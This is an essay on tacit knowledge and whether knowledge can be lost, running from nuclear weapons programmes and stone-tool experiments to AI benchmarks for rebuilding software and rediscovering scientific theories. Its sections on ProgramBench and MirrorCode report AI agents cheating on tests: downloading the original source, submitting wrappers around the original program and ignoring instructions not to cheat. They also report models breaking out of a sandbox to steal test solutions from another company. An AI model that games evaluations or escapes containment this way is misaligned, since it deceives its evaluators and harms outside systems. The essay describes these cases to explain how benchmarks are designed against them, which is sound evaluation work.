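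MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. The staff had very powerful computer models but insisted that using them well took judgement, which designers acquired from senior colleagues and from seeing the results of real tests. Some remembered that when testing stopped for three years from 1958, younger staff came to trust their calculations more and more as older colleagues left. When testing resumed, one test showed that the calculations had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on the weapons. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of the argument, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the United States by 1995.

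The third body of evidence is the history of later weapons programmes, most of which had much more help than the Livermore physicists. The dates in the table are from MacKenzie, and some are approximate.

| Programme | What it could draw on | Start | First successful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Los Alamos) | Published physics and wartime research | 1942 | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | A detailed diagram and description of an American bomb, from a spy | 1945 | 1949 |
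| Britain | More than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual compiled from memory | 1947 | 1952 |
| United States (Livermore, as a second weapons laboratory) | Los Alamos's records, though the two laboratories were on poor terms | 1952 | 1955 |
| France | Some scientists who had worked on nuclear materials during the war | 1955 | 1960 |
| China | Soviet training and equipment, and shredded Soviet documents that were still legible | About 1955 | 1964 |

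The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy an American bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet team, said that the stolen information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. The British had hoped that their manual would spare them most of the work done at Los Alamos. They planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. The British team also changed the design. American officials said that Pakistan later received a proven design from China and still needed several years to master part of it.

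Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq acquired a great deal of specialised machinery, relevant computer programs and a thorough collection of published research, but it still had no working weapon when the war began. A shortage of skilled people was one of the main reasons.

These histories are suggestive, but the dates are a poor measure of how much tacit knowledge the work required. Every country on the list also had to produce its own nuclear material, which can take longer than the design, and some had less money or less reason to hurry. Livermore is a clearer case because it could draw on the existing American stock. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed even though its staff had access to Los Alamos's records, and the first explosion was too weak to destroy the test tower. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new. The foreign programmes had less information, yet all seem to have succeeded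 at their first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that these successes counted against the strongest version of their argument.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also conceded that people would still know after a long gap that nuclear weapons were possible, and would therefore be less likely to give up. They accepted that some of the skills also exist in civilian nuclear power and other military work, so they would not disappear with the weapons laboratories. They also granted that the programmes on record may have been more elaborate than necessary, since all of them aimed at more than a crude device. The designers' testimony needs some caution too, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that computers could not replace their judgement helped their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that even the minority of designers who supported a ban did not deny the role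 of tacit knowledge.

Dennis reviewed much of the same history in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, written for the CIA's journal in 2013. He concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge would probably make a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but was unlikely to stop it. He also pointed out that machines can take over work that once required skill. The polymerase chain reaction, a standard method for copying DNA, once depended on each laboratory having a technician with "golden hands", and now laboratories buy a machine for it.

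The evidence suggests that losing tacit knowledge is more likely to delay the rebuilding of nuclear weapons than to prevent it permanently. Later work on disarmament gives this knowledge a smaller role. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats its gradual loss as one of several changes, alongside the dismantling of the materials and institutions that support the weapons.

### Fogbank

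The United States has already lost and recovered one piece of this knowledge. Fogbank is a secret material in the W76 warhead, which the US Navy carries on its Trident missiles. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, came to refurbish them, it no longer knew how to make Fogbank. According to Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, blamed the NNSA for keeping "few records of the process" in the 1980s and found that almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left. The refurbishment had to wait while experts went through the old records.

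In its own account, published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency agreed that it had closed the plant and lost experienced people to retirement, but it considered the difficulties normal for anyone starting to produce a complex material. It said that it had solved all the problems and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

Better records might not have been enough. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* links to an article in a Los Alamos journal, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), and gives its technical lesson as "It's the impurity, stupid!" According to the popular website Historic Mysteries, a much weaker source, the material needed a certain impurity, and modern cleaning methods removed the substance that produced it. The original makers apparently did not know that the impurity mattered. If this is right, Fogbank closely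 resembles the case of the TEA laser and its short wire. The makers could have written down everything they thought important and still left out the impurity.

Fogbank is good evidence that an organisation can lose a working process within a few decades, even when it owns the documents and has access to all the secret information in them. It is weaker evidence for uninvention, because the agency recovered the process. People had cited Fogbank as a reason to build new kinds of warhead instead of refurbishing old ones. Nuclear Watch New Mexico emphasised the recovery in its reply, arguing that the agency had only needed to put some effort into making the material again.

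### Baseline tests

MacKenzie cites flint knapping, or stone flaking, as a skill that died out in industrial societies and that archaeologists believe they have recovered. He adds that nobody can be sure the modern skill is the same as the ancient one. Other researchers have asked whether people needed to learn knapping from one another.

Baseline tests put Tennie and colleagues' Island Test into practice with real participants, who get no demonstration, description or finished example. One success is enough to show that people can reproduce a technology without copying, and further successes replicate that result. A failure is much weaker evidence that copying is necessary, since the participant may have been bored or run out of time.

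Snyder and colleagues ran their roped-box experiment with 28 adults in southwestern Germany. Researchers in earlier studies had told participants they were there to learn knapping, but in this experiment a sharp edge was only a means to a cash reward. Of the 25 participants who knew no knapping technique beforehand, 22 placed the glass core on a hard surface and struck it from above, 20 struck it while holding it, 20 knocked it against a fixed stone and 10 threw something. Most people used several of these methods. They took 36 minutes on average to break off a first usable edge, and only three of the 28 made and used a cutting tool as their first solution.

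The 28 participants produced 1,172 flakes. The flakes' edge angles matched those of Oldowan flakes, but their striking surfaces were shallower. Earlier work has also distinguished beginners' flakes from experts'. So the participants discovered how to knap but did not become skilled at it. Tennie, who led the study, says in the University of Tübingen's *Early stone tools were not rocket science* that most researchers he and his colleagues asked beforehand did not predict the result.

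### Keeping participants naive

Livermore's participants knew what they were trying to design, but Snyder and colleagues had to hide even the subject of their study, because a volunteer who knew it was about stone tools could have looked up the answer beforehand. They advertised a study of human problem-solving, tested people one at a time and banned smartphones. They asked about previous experience of stone tools only after the test, because asking earlier would have given participants a hint. Asking afterwards means that experimenters can't choose naive people in advance and may have to discard some results. They also have to rely on participants' memories, and someone might have forgotten a documentary they saw as a child.

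Participants who had not made a cutting tool after two hours received a wedge of painted glass for one attempt at the box. The wedge could cut the rope but could not have been made by knapping, so participants could learn from it that a sharp edge would help, but not how to make one. One more participant then made and used cutting tools.

Parts of the procedure may have helped participants more than the experimenters intended. The glass hemispheres were an easy shape to knap, whereas someone in the wild would first have to find a suitable stone. If participants opened the box in some other way, the experimenter asked them not to do it again, which gradually narrowed their options. After about five minutes of inactivity or failed attempts, the experimenter offered a new piece of glass, which may have suggested that the glass was meant to be broken. Snyder and colleagues accept that the set-up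 may have steered people towards cutting, but point out that it did not show them how to make a cutting tool.

### The problem with modern adults

Cuartero Monteagudo's point about glass is part of a broader objection that no modern adult is naive in the way an early human ancestor was. The participants had also grown up with knives and hammers, and could reason about the problem in words. People today may be able to knap without a lesson because of other things they have already learned from people.

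Snyder and colleagues can cite the two participants who had never heard of stone tools, who between them used three of the four techniques. They also found no significant differences between participants with more and less previous knowledge, but some of the groups had only one or two people, so this is weak evidence. They recommend repeating the test with children and in other cultures, which would address part of the objection.

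Tests on apes avoid the problem of prior knowledge more completely, because researchers can choose captive animals that nobody has trained or raised like a human child and that have not seen documentaries. R. V. S. Wright introduced the baited box in a study of an orangutan published in 1972. In more recent tests, untrained chimpanzees neither made nor used stone flakes, but orangutans discovered one of the four techniques, striking a stone against a fixed surface.

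Chimpanzees are more closely related to humans than orangutans are, so relatedness to humans alone does not explain these results. Snyder and colleagues suggest that the relevant mental abilities may have developed in the human line after it split from that of chimpanzees. That is possible, but the chimpanzees may also have been uninterested in the task or clumsy with the stones. The orangutans do show that an animal without human culture can discover at least one technique.

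Neither the apes nor the adults closely match early toolmakers. The apes lack human culture but are the wrong species. The adults are more closely related to the toolmakers, but they have far too much culture to stand in for them. Snyder and colleagues conclude that early stone flakes are no longer unequivocal evidence that their makers copied techniques from one another. Their results support this fairly careful conclusion, but don't show that the toolmakers actually worked out the techniques alone.

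### Borrowing an expert's hands

A participant in a baseline test can have the right plan but fail for lack of physical skill. *Stone tool shaping without direct cultural transmission* (Ferar, Moos and colleagues, 2026) separates planning from physical skill with the "puppet method". A person who has never knapped, the "puppeteer", tries to reproduce a target shape by telling an expert knapper, the "puppet", which piece to remove next. The puppet strikes only if she is at least 90% sure of removing that piece with one flake. She never sees the target, and the puppeteer may not describe it or ask for more than one flake at a time.

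In the first study, four puppeteers tried to shape glass into 12 invented forms that the puppet could not have known. Two people then matched each finished piece to the target it most resembled. One matched 27 of the 45 pieces correctly and the other matched 26, where guessing would have given about four. The puppeteers had therefore planned sequences of blows that produced roughly the right shape, although the puppet helped them learn something about how glass breaks whenever it refused an instruction as impossible.

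The second study used a handaxe, a teardrop-shaped tool that appears in the archaeological record from about 1.9 to 1.6 million years ago. Many archaeologists believe that its makers must have copied the shaping method from one another. The researchers showed the puppeteers a plastic model, left smooth so that flake scars would not reveal the method. Two puppeteers made five attempts in total. Three specialists in stone tools, who did not know the purpose of the study, then assessed the results. All three either classed the same piece as a handaxe or said they would not be surprised to see it described as one. One specialist said the same of a second piece.

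This is much weaker evidence than the first study. The specialists rated the best piece's resemblance to the target at an average of 2.7 out of 9, compared with 7.5 for pieces by expert knappers that the specialists classed as handaxes. The puppet knew that the target was a handaxe and had made handaxes before, so she might have adjusted her blows without meaning to. Ferar and colleagues acknowledge this, but say it would be hard to find a skilled knapper who did not know what a handaxe looks like. The six puppeteers across the two studies are also among the paper's authors, and one of the two people who sorted the glass pieces had helped to design the study. A repeat using volunteers unconnected to the project would be more convincing. The puppeteers would still be adults who can speak, however, and Ferar and colleagues note that language itself depends on copying other people.

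## Rebuilding software without the source code

A copy of a program is much easier to judge than a copy of a handaxe. Ferar and colleagues needed three specialists to decide whether a piece of glass counted as a handaxe, but a software tester can give the original program and the copy the same input and have a computer compare the results, thousands of times if needed.

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and change. A compiler translates it into an executable, the file that the computer runs. Most users have only the executable, so a tester can provide a working program without the source code that shows how it works. Each experiment on the program takes seconds, and mistakes don't use up materials. The tester also knows that the task is possible on the equipment provided, because the original program runs on it.

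Software has two disadvantages as a test subject. The source code of many programs is public, so an AI model may have read it during training. An agent can also observe everything relevant about a program by typing commands, whereas building a laser or measuring sapphire can depend on physical details such as the amount of grease on a thread. These tests can show whether an agent can work out what a program does and reproduce its behavior, but they reveal little about skills that involve hands and materials.

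### ProgramBench

A team based mainly at Meta released *ProgramBench* in May 2026. It contains 200 programs that people run by typing commands. They range from small utilities to large, widely used programs such as the video converter FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the interpreter for the PHP programming language. The median program has 8,635 lines of source code, and the largest has 2.7 million. *SpecFirst* (2026), which uses the same programs to test a method for coding agents, lists 28 as easy, 143 as medium and 29 as hard.

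The team turned each open-source project into a task in four steps, with an AI agent doing most of the work:

1. The agent compiled the project's source code into an executable.
2. While it still had the source code, the agent wrote tests. Each test ran the program on some input and recorded what a user could observe, such as the text it printed or the files it created. The agent kept track of which lines of source code the tests had exercised and wrote more tests to reach the others.
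3. The agent removed the source code and anything else that described how the program worked inside, but kept the instructions for users.
4. The team copied the executable and these instructions into a fresh container, an isolated environment on a computer. They added sample files that a model might not be able to make for itself, such as images.

The AI agent starts with this container. It can run the program any number of times and has up to six hours to write new source code, in any programming language, and a script that compiles it. The team then runs the hidden tests, which the agent never sees, on the result.

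One of the tests for zstd, a program that compresses files, compresses some random data and then runs the program's check on the compressed file, which must succeed. The test then changes one byte in the middle of the file and runs the check again, which must fail. An agent that had only tried compressing and decompressing undamaged files could easily miss this behavior.

Tests that an AI agent writes may be too easy, so the team ran them on a dummy program that did nothing useful. Without quality control, the dummy passed 18.5% of the tests on average. Automatic checks for weak tests brought this down to 3.7%. The team deleted the tests that the dummy still passed, along with any that the original program didn't pass every time. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program.

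The tests could also be unfair, since the agent that wrote them had seen the source code and the agent under test had not. The team checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used a command or option missing from the documentation. An agent can find every expected output by running the same command on the original program, if it thinks to do so.

Passing every test doesn't prove that a copy is complete. The tests ran an average of 79.7% of the lines in the original programs, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests, but only 46.7% of the lines in FFmpeg. A test can also run a line of code without checking everything the line does. A failed test, however, shows that the copy behaves differently from the original on at least one input.

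### Isolating the agent

*ProgramBench* at first let agents use the internet. In one early trial, Claude Opus 4.5 worked out which project the program came from, apparently from its help text, and downloaded the source code. Agents also occasionally submitted a wrapper, a few lines of code that passed every command to the original executable.

The team then tried telling agents not to cheat and checking afterwards whether they had. Nine AI judges from three companies' model families read the record of each attempt, and the team counted the attempt as cheating if at least five judges did.

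By this rule, the team flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, about a fifth for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and only 1% for GPT 5 mini. Most of the flagged attempts involved looking up source code. But the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for the Claude and Gemini models, often over cases that people might also find hard to judge. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of general-purpose libraries that the original program used and that were already on the machine. Five judges called this cheating and four did not. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but they are high enough to show that agents don't reliably obey such an instruction.

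The team switched to physical and technical barriers, most of which block one particular route to the answer:

- The container has no internet connection, so the agent can't download the source code.
- The agent has permission to run the executable but not to read the file, so it can't use tools that turn an executable back into readable code.
- The team compiles the original in a different container. When it used a single container and deleted the source code afterwards, agents found leftover files that gave away parts of the answer.
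- It wipes the project's version history, which could identify the original.
- Before scoring, it deletes any file identical to the original executable, which makes a wrapper useless.

These barriers work only if the container is secure. Import AI reported in July 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken out of the company's research environment while working on ExploitGym, a computer security test. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took the test's solutions from its database. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, so this was not an ordinary coding test. But testers who isolate a capable agent now have to consider deliberate escape attempts as well as files left behind by accident.

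### MirrorCode

Epoch AI and METR, which both measure what AI systems can do, developed MirrorCode. They published preliminary results in April 2026 and the full benchmark in June. It has only 25 target programs, but agents get much more time and money to rebuild them. The programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics.

The agent gets much the same information as in ProgramBench but also, according to Epoch AI, some of the tests that will count towards its score. It can run its copy against these tests at any time. This makes the task easier, because the agent can learn which parts of the program matter and how well its attempts are working.

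Visible tests also give the agent a new way to cheat. It could store the correct answers in a table and look them up instead of rebuilding the program. MirrorCode therefore includes held-out tests, which the agent never sees while working. These make up 34% of the tests on average, so a table of the visible answers would fail about a third of all the tests.

Held-out tests can also reveal a less blatant problem, where an agent concentrates on passing the tests it can see and neglects what the user wanted. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) let agents see tests of individual features and held back tests that combined the same features in realistic ways. An agent that does much better on the visible tests may have this problem.

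To pass a MirrorCode test, the copy must print exactly the same text as the original, including error messages. The main score counts a program as solved only if the copy passes every test. A later section explains how much this all-or-nothing scoring can affect a result. Scoring takes place in a separate sandbox that does not contain the original program, so a wrapper that simply calls the original would not work. The scoring code compares only recorded outputs, so the agent cannot interfere with it. The developers also asked agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded against the final version of the system.

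According to *ProgramBench*, the preliminary version of MirrorCode used four programs that its developers had checked by hand and thought a human engineer could rebuild under similar conditions. The ProgramBench team thought this kind of judgement was too subjective to apply to 200 programs. The eighth decimal place of a result, for example, is irrelevant in many programs but important in one that calculates a satellite's path. The team therefore decided that tests could cover anything the original program reliably did. Choosing programs by hand makes the tasks more likely to be reasonable, but the results may generalize less well to other software.

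### Results in 2026

ProgramBench scores rose very quickly. In the table, "nearly rebuilt" means that the copy passed at least 95% of the hidden tests.

| Date | Test | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | *ProgramBench* paper | No program fully rebuilt. Claude Opus 4.7 nearly rebuilt 3% |
| 11 May 2026 | *ProgramBench* leaderboard | GPT-5.5 fully rebuilt 0.5%, or one program, and nearly rebuilt 13.5% |
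| June 2026 | MirrorCode launch | Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% |
| October 2026 | Copies of the ProgramBench leaderboard | About 70% nearly rebuilt |

The percentages for the two benchmarks aren't comparable, because the programs, budgets and visible information all differ.

The low scores in the first *ProgramBench* results may be partly due to how little work some models did. GPT 5.4 averaged 16 model calls per program, at a cost of 33 cents, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475, at a cost of about $27. Agents ended 98.1% of all runs themselves, so the six-hour limit was rarely the problem. The GPT-5.5 entry five days later used a newer model at a very high effort setting. But more effort doesn't always produce a better copy, since Claude Opus 4.7 did better than Sonnet 4.6 with about a fifth as many calls.

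A score listed for one model can also partly reflect another model's work. Claude Fable 5, a public model that Anthropic released in 2026 with extra safeguards, refused some test prompts and sent others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on 100% of ProgramBench tasks. The instructions to agents describe the test as "a reverse-engineering benchmark", which may have triggered safeguards against hacking. Fable 5's early scores on the test are therefore a poor guide to its ability.

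The MirrorCode results include much longer tasks, such as rebuilding gotree, a set of tools for studying evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of source code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need between 2 and 17 weeks without AI. The best copies passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a command for editing dates. Hardly any users would notice the difference, but gotree still counted as unsolved under the strict rule.

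The human figure is an estimate, and its upper end is more than eight times its lower end. ProgramBench didn't time any people either, and guesses that an average task would take an individual or team days, perhaps weeks or months. The results are therefore good evidence that AI systems can rebuild substantial programs, but they show only roughly how much faster AI systems are than people.

At launch, GPT-5.5 had a solve rate of 44% on MirrorCode and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Failed copies usually still passed at least 90% of the tests. Across all the models, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect copy and four more had a copy that passed over 99% of tests, according to the MirrorCode paper as quoted in Import AI. The agents had the most trouble with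 ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also struggled with a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email.

Reports differ on whether any model rebuilt the largest programs. The Decoder wrote that no model solved any of the large tasks, while a passage in Import AI counts pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code, as a success for Opus 4.7. The most likely explanation is that the paper counted a near-perfect copy as a success, as it did with gotree.

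Some of the failures might have become successes with more money. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that one run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. A reader argued in a comment on that newsletter that most of the target programs were collections of separate, standard functions, which an AI model could write one at a time after seeing many similar examples in training. This is a reasonable objection to treating a rebuilt 16,000-line program as proof that a model can design any system of that size. But the agent still has to discover what each function does and make them all work together, without being given a list of the functions.

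Epoch AI's leaderboard now excludes the small programs and uses only the 15 medium and large ones, each in two programming languages. One is a mainstream language, usually Go, and the other is usually Ada, which has far less public code for a model to learn from. Each attempt can last up to seven days and use up to 10 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), while the paper allowed 1 billion for most programs. Its scores can't be compared directly with the 56% at launch because the programs are harder and the budget is larger.

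### Other information conditions

An existing program can help an agent even when the goal isn't to copy it exactly. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had worked in parallel to write a compiler for the C programming language. The project took almost 2,000 sessions, cost about $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The agents had no internet access, but they had test suites and GCC, an established C compiler.

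GCC was most useful when the agents reached the kernel. Compiling it is a single huge task, so all 16 kept running into the same fault and overwriting one another's repairs. Carlini let them test parts of the kernel separately by compiling most of its files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it failed, at least one of them was probably responsible, and the agents could narrow the search by compiling some of them with GCC instead.

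The finished compiler still relied on GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all its optimisations turned off. Carlini also designed the tests and changed them as the work went on, so the project was a demonstration of what agents could do with expert support rather than a controlled test of what they could do alone. C has a detailed public standard, and the source code of several C compilers is public, so the agents' model had probably been trained on a great deal of material about the target.

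Decompilation gives an agent much more of the answer than watching the program run. An executable contains every instruction that the computer will carry out, and a decompiler turns these instructions back into something that looks like source code. The result is hard to follow because the programmers' comments and most of their variable and function names are usually missing, but it contains the whole method. *ProgramBench* distinguishes decompilation, which aims to recover the original implementation, from its own task, which accepts any implementation that behaves the same way. An agent that rebuilds a program from decompiled code has shown that it can understand and tidy up someone else's method, but not that it could have found a method by watching the program run.

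In PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, an AI agent gets one of 20 machine-learning papers and has to write code that repeats the paper's experiments. The agent may search the internet but may not look at the authors' own code. It has a description of the method but no working example, like a laser builder who had the published articles but never visited a working laser. Details that the authors left out, perhaps because they seemed obvious, can stop the agent just as the capacitor stopped the builders. OpenAI gave the agents a short addendum that clarified some of these details, which made the test fairer but removed some of the gaps that would matter in a study of tacit knowledge.

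Scoring is also harder without an original to run. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to divide the 20 replications into 8,316 smaller requirements, and used an AI model to judge whether an agent had met each one. The best agent in the first results scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for the best AI model. Those models are now long out of date, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

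*ReproBAIT* (2026) tests whether having the full paper helps coding agents rebuild AI tools for biology described in earlier research. The agents get either the full paper or only its abstract. Agents with only the abstract still performed strongly. They may have worked out the missing details from general knowledge of the field, or remembered them.

### Leakage through training data

Nearly all the programs in these tests are open source, and the models have probably read at least some of their code during training. Testers can remove the source code from the container, but they can't remove it from a model's memory. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether an AI system can produce a working copy. But if the test is supposed to show that the agent can work out a program from its behaviour, a success that relies on remembered code is a false positive.

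A model may have memorized long stretches of the original code word for word, or it may have retained only how the program works. It may also have learned from other texts that describe the same thing, such as a tutorial or a translation of the program into another language. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call training data that restates test material in other words "soft contamination", and warn that it makes scores a biased guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar problems.

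A memorisation screen checks for signs that a model knows things about the target that it couldn't have learned during the test. *ReproBAIT* used two such screens on 72 attempts, 24 for each of three tools.

In the first check, an AI judge read the record of each attempt and looked for details of the original software that weren't in the materials provided. It found clear evidence of recall in 7 attempts and suggestive evidence in another 17. Of these 24 attempts, 17 involved ProteinMPNN, a tool for designing proteins. The judge flagged slightly more attempts when the agent had the full paper (14 of 36) than when it had only the abstract (10 of 36). This is odd if the check measures only memory, and suggests that the judge sometimes mistook information from the paper for recall.

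The second check compared the agent's code with the original, counting only exact matches of at least 25 tokens in a row because shorter ones often happen by chance. The overlap was again largest for ProteinMPNN, where an average of 6.3% of Claude Opus 5's code matched when the model had only the abstract. For one of the other tools, the overlap never exceeded 0.3%. Memory of the original code therefore differed greatly between tools, which an average over all three would have hidden.

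Text matching can't detect when a model remembers how a function works but writes it differently. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes a test for this. The researchers gave the opening line of a function to a model that had seen the function in training and to a reference model. A separate AI agent then ran the code each produced to check whether it behaved like the original function. If only the first model's code did, the training data was probably responsible, whereas if both did, the function was probably easy to guess. This is a better test of memory than text matching, but it requires a similar model that hasn't seen the code, which outside testers rarely have for a commercial system.

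MirrorCode also screened its target programs for signs of memorisation. Epoch AI reports that AI models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild others that did. If the models had mainly been reciting code from memory, the opposite pattern should have appeared. Epoch AI concludes that memory didn't dominate the results, and expects the models' abilities to carry over to programs they have never seen, but says it can't rule out some contribution from memory.

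That caution is justified, because the same pattern could appear even if memory helped a lot. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of rebuilding a small, obscure program it has never seen, and a 30% chance of rebuilding a much harder, famous program whose code it has memorised. Without that memory, its chance on the famous program would be only 5%. The model would still do better on the obscure program, even though memory made it six times as likely to rebuild the famous one. To measure the effect of memory, testers would have to compare programs of similar difficulty. A clean result on the screen is also limited evidence, since a model may remember more than the screen can detect.

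Another approach is to stop agents from simply copying out what they remember. *ProgramBench* repeated its test but required agents to use a different programming language from the original. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose by 4.2% for all three GPT models and hardly changed for the rest. The Claude models may have scored lower because they could no longer rely on memory, or because they had chosen a suitable language the first time and then had to use a worse one. The rise for the GPT models suggests that the choice of language matters in its own right. A model that remembers how a program is organised can also still use that knowledge in another language.

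Epoch AI keeps three of MirrorCode's 25 targets private. This should keep those tasks out of future training data, but it doesn't help if a model was already trained on the programs' code. The most convincing test would pair a substantial program that was never published with a public one of similar size and difficulty. If agents did equally well on both, memory would be unlikely to explain their success. Companies have plenty of unpublished software, though they may be reluctant to let outsiders test AI systems on it. For older targets, researchers can also try vintage models, which are trained only on text from before the target existed.

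## Rediscovering a theory from earlier knowledge

A software tester can rule out remembered answers by using an unpublished program, but every current language model was trained on textbooks, histories and popular articles about relativity and natural selection. To test whether a model could have derived such a theory from earlier knowledge, a tester has to remove the answer from the model, disguise the problem, or choose a problem where remembering the answer doesn't help.

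*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably stop it from using later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. For example, a model asked for investment advice as of 1928 might be cautious because its training data covers the 1929 crash.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested testing models on a discovery so recent that they shouldn't know it yet. In one case, an AI system given only introductory information proposed a hypothesis in microbiology that matched researchers' unpublished findings. But a new discovery soon gets into training data, so nobody can repeat the test on later models. Researchers also often discuss a result before they publish it.

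### The Einstein Test

Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for a historical test in May 2026. Their Einstein Test has five steps:

1. The developers submit their AI system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and collects all the knowledge that existed before it, leaving out anything later. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test, but the testers check that it has no other outside knowledge.
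3. The testing team tells the system which unsolved problems scientists faced at the time.
4. Another team of experts acts as a research assistant. When the system asks for experimental data, the team supplies them if scientists of the period had them or could have obtained them. Otherwise the team says that the experiment isn't feasible, and the system can design a different one, which the team then has to carry out.
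5. The system works until it declares success, insists on a wrong answer or gives up. It passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or better.

Research assistants make this test more realistic than one with a fixed dataset, because choosing what to measure is part of discovery. But the assistants know the answer, and the system could pick up hints from how they respond. The Livermore laboratory dealt with this in the 1960s by allowing its bomb committee to communicate with the young physicists only in writing, and the same rule would be sensible here.

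Benrimoh and colleagues warn that the guidance in step 3 could point to facts that only look important in hindsight. Their own example for special relativity has this problem. They suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But Einstein derived time dilation from his theory, and physicists in 1904 had not observed moving clocks running slow, so a system that received this question would already have part of the answer.

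The proposal leaves the time limit, the choice of experts and the number of breakthroughs for others to decide. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a simpler version, in which a model trained on text up to 1911 would have to discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The cut-off date matters a great deal because Einstein had already published one of the theory's central ideas, that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, in a 1907 review article. The training text could include that article, in which case the model would have to develop the idea without having to come up with it.

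### Training only on old text

The most direct way to withhold a theory from a model is to train it only on text from before the theory existed. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one such "vintage model" in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They suggest testing whether vintage models can arrive at later inventions, such as Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Turing's 1936 paper on computation.

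Some information from after Talkie's cutoff date still got into its training data. The model can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, list some of his laws, and give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Library catalogues can misdate modern documents, and old books can contain modern introductions and footnotes. The team used a program to remove anachronistic documents, but it missed some. If the training data cover the United Nations, they may also cover computers, so a successful reinvention of Turing's ideas would be hard to interpret.

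Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced some leaks to the dates in a library catalogue. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cut-off, but some of its answers drew on the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The catalogue sometimes dated a journal by the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s could be mistaken for a text from before 1914. This is a serious problem for a physics test, since scientific journals often run for many decades.

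The text scanned from old pages is also full of errors. In a controlled experiment, Levine and colleagues found that training on machine-read text was 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI systems read old print more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts into the text, so using them to fix the errors can create new leaks of later knowledge.

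Teaching a vintage model to answer questions can cause more leakage. The Talkie team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier, smaller version answered in the numbered lists typical of web articles. Michael Hla's GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters trained on text from before 1900, learned from answers that modern language models had written freely. Luo and colleagues required every word in TypewriterLM's training answers, apart from a few basic function words, to come from a passage written before the cut-off, but a modern model still wrote some of the questions.

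To measure leakage, they asked the models about historical events before and after each cut-off. The table gives the results for the versions that can answer questions, along with the original versions' scores on a multiple-choice test of school science.

| | GPT-1900 | TypewriterLM | Talkie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.29 billion | 7.24 billion | 13 billion |
| Cut-off | 1900 | 1913 | 1930 |
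| Showed knowledge of events before the cut-off | 13.5% | 20.3% | 53.3% |
| Showed knowledge of events after the cut-off | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Harder school science questions answered correctly | 23.9% | 27.9% | 35.6% |

The leakage rates are low, but partly because the smaller models contain little information about anything. The leakage test used events from Wikipedia's timelines, so it could also miss a leaked physics textbook, and one textbook might be enough to spoil a test of rediscovery.

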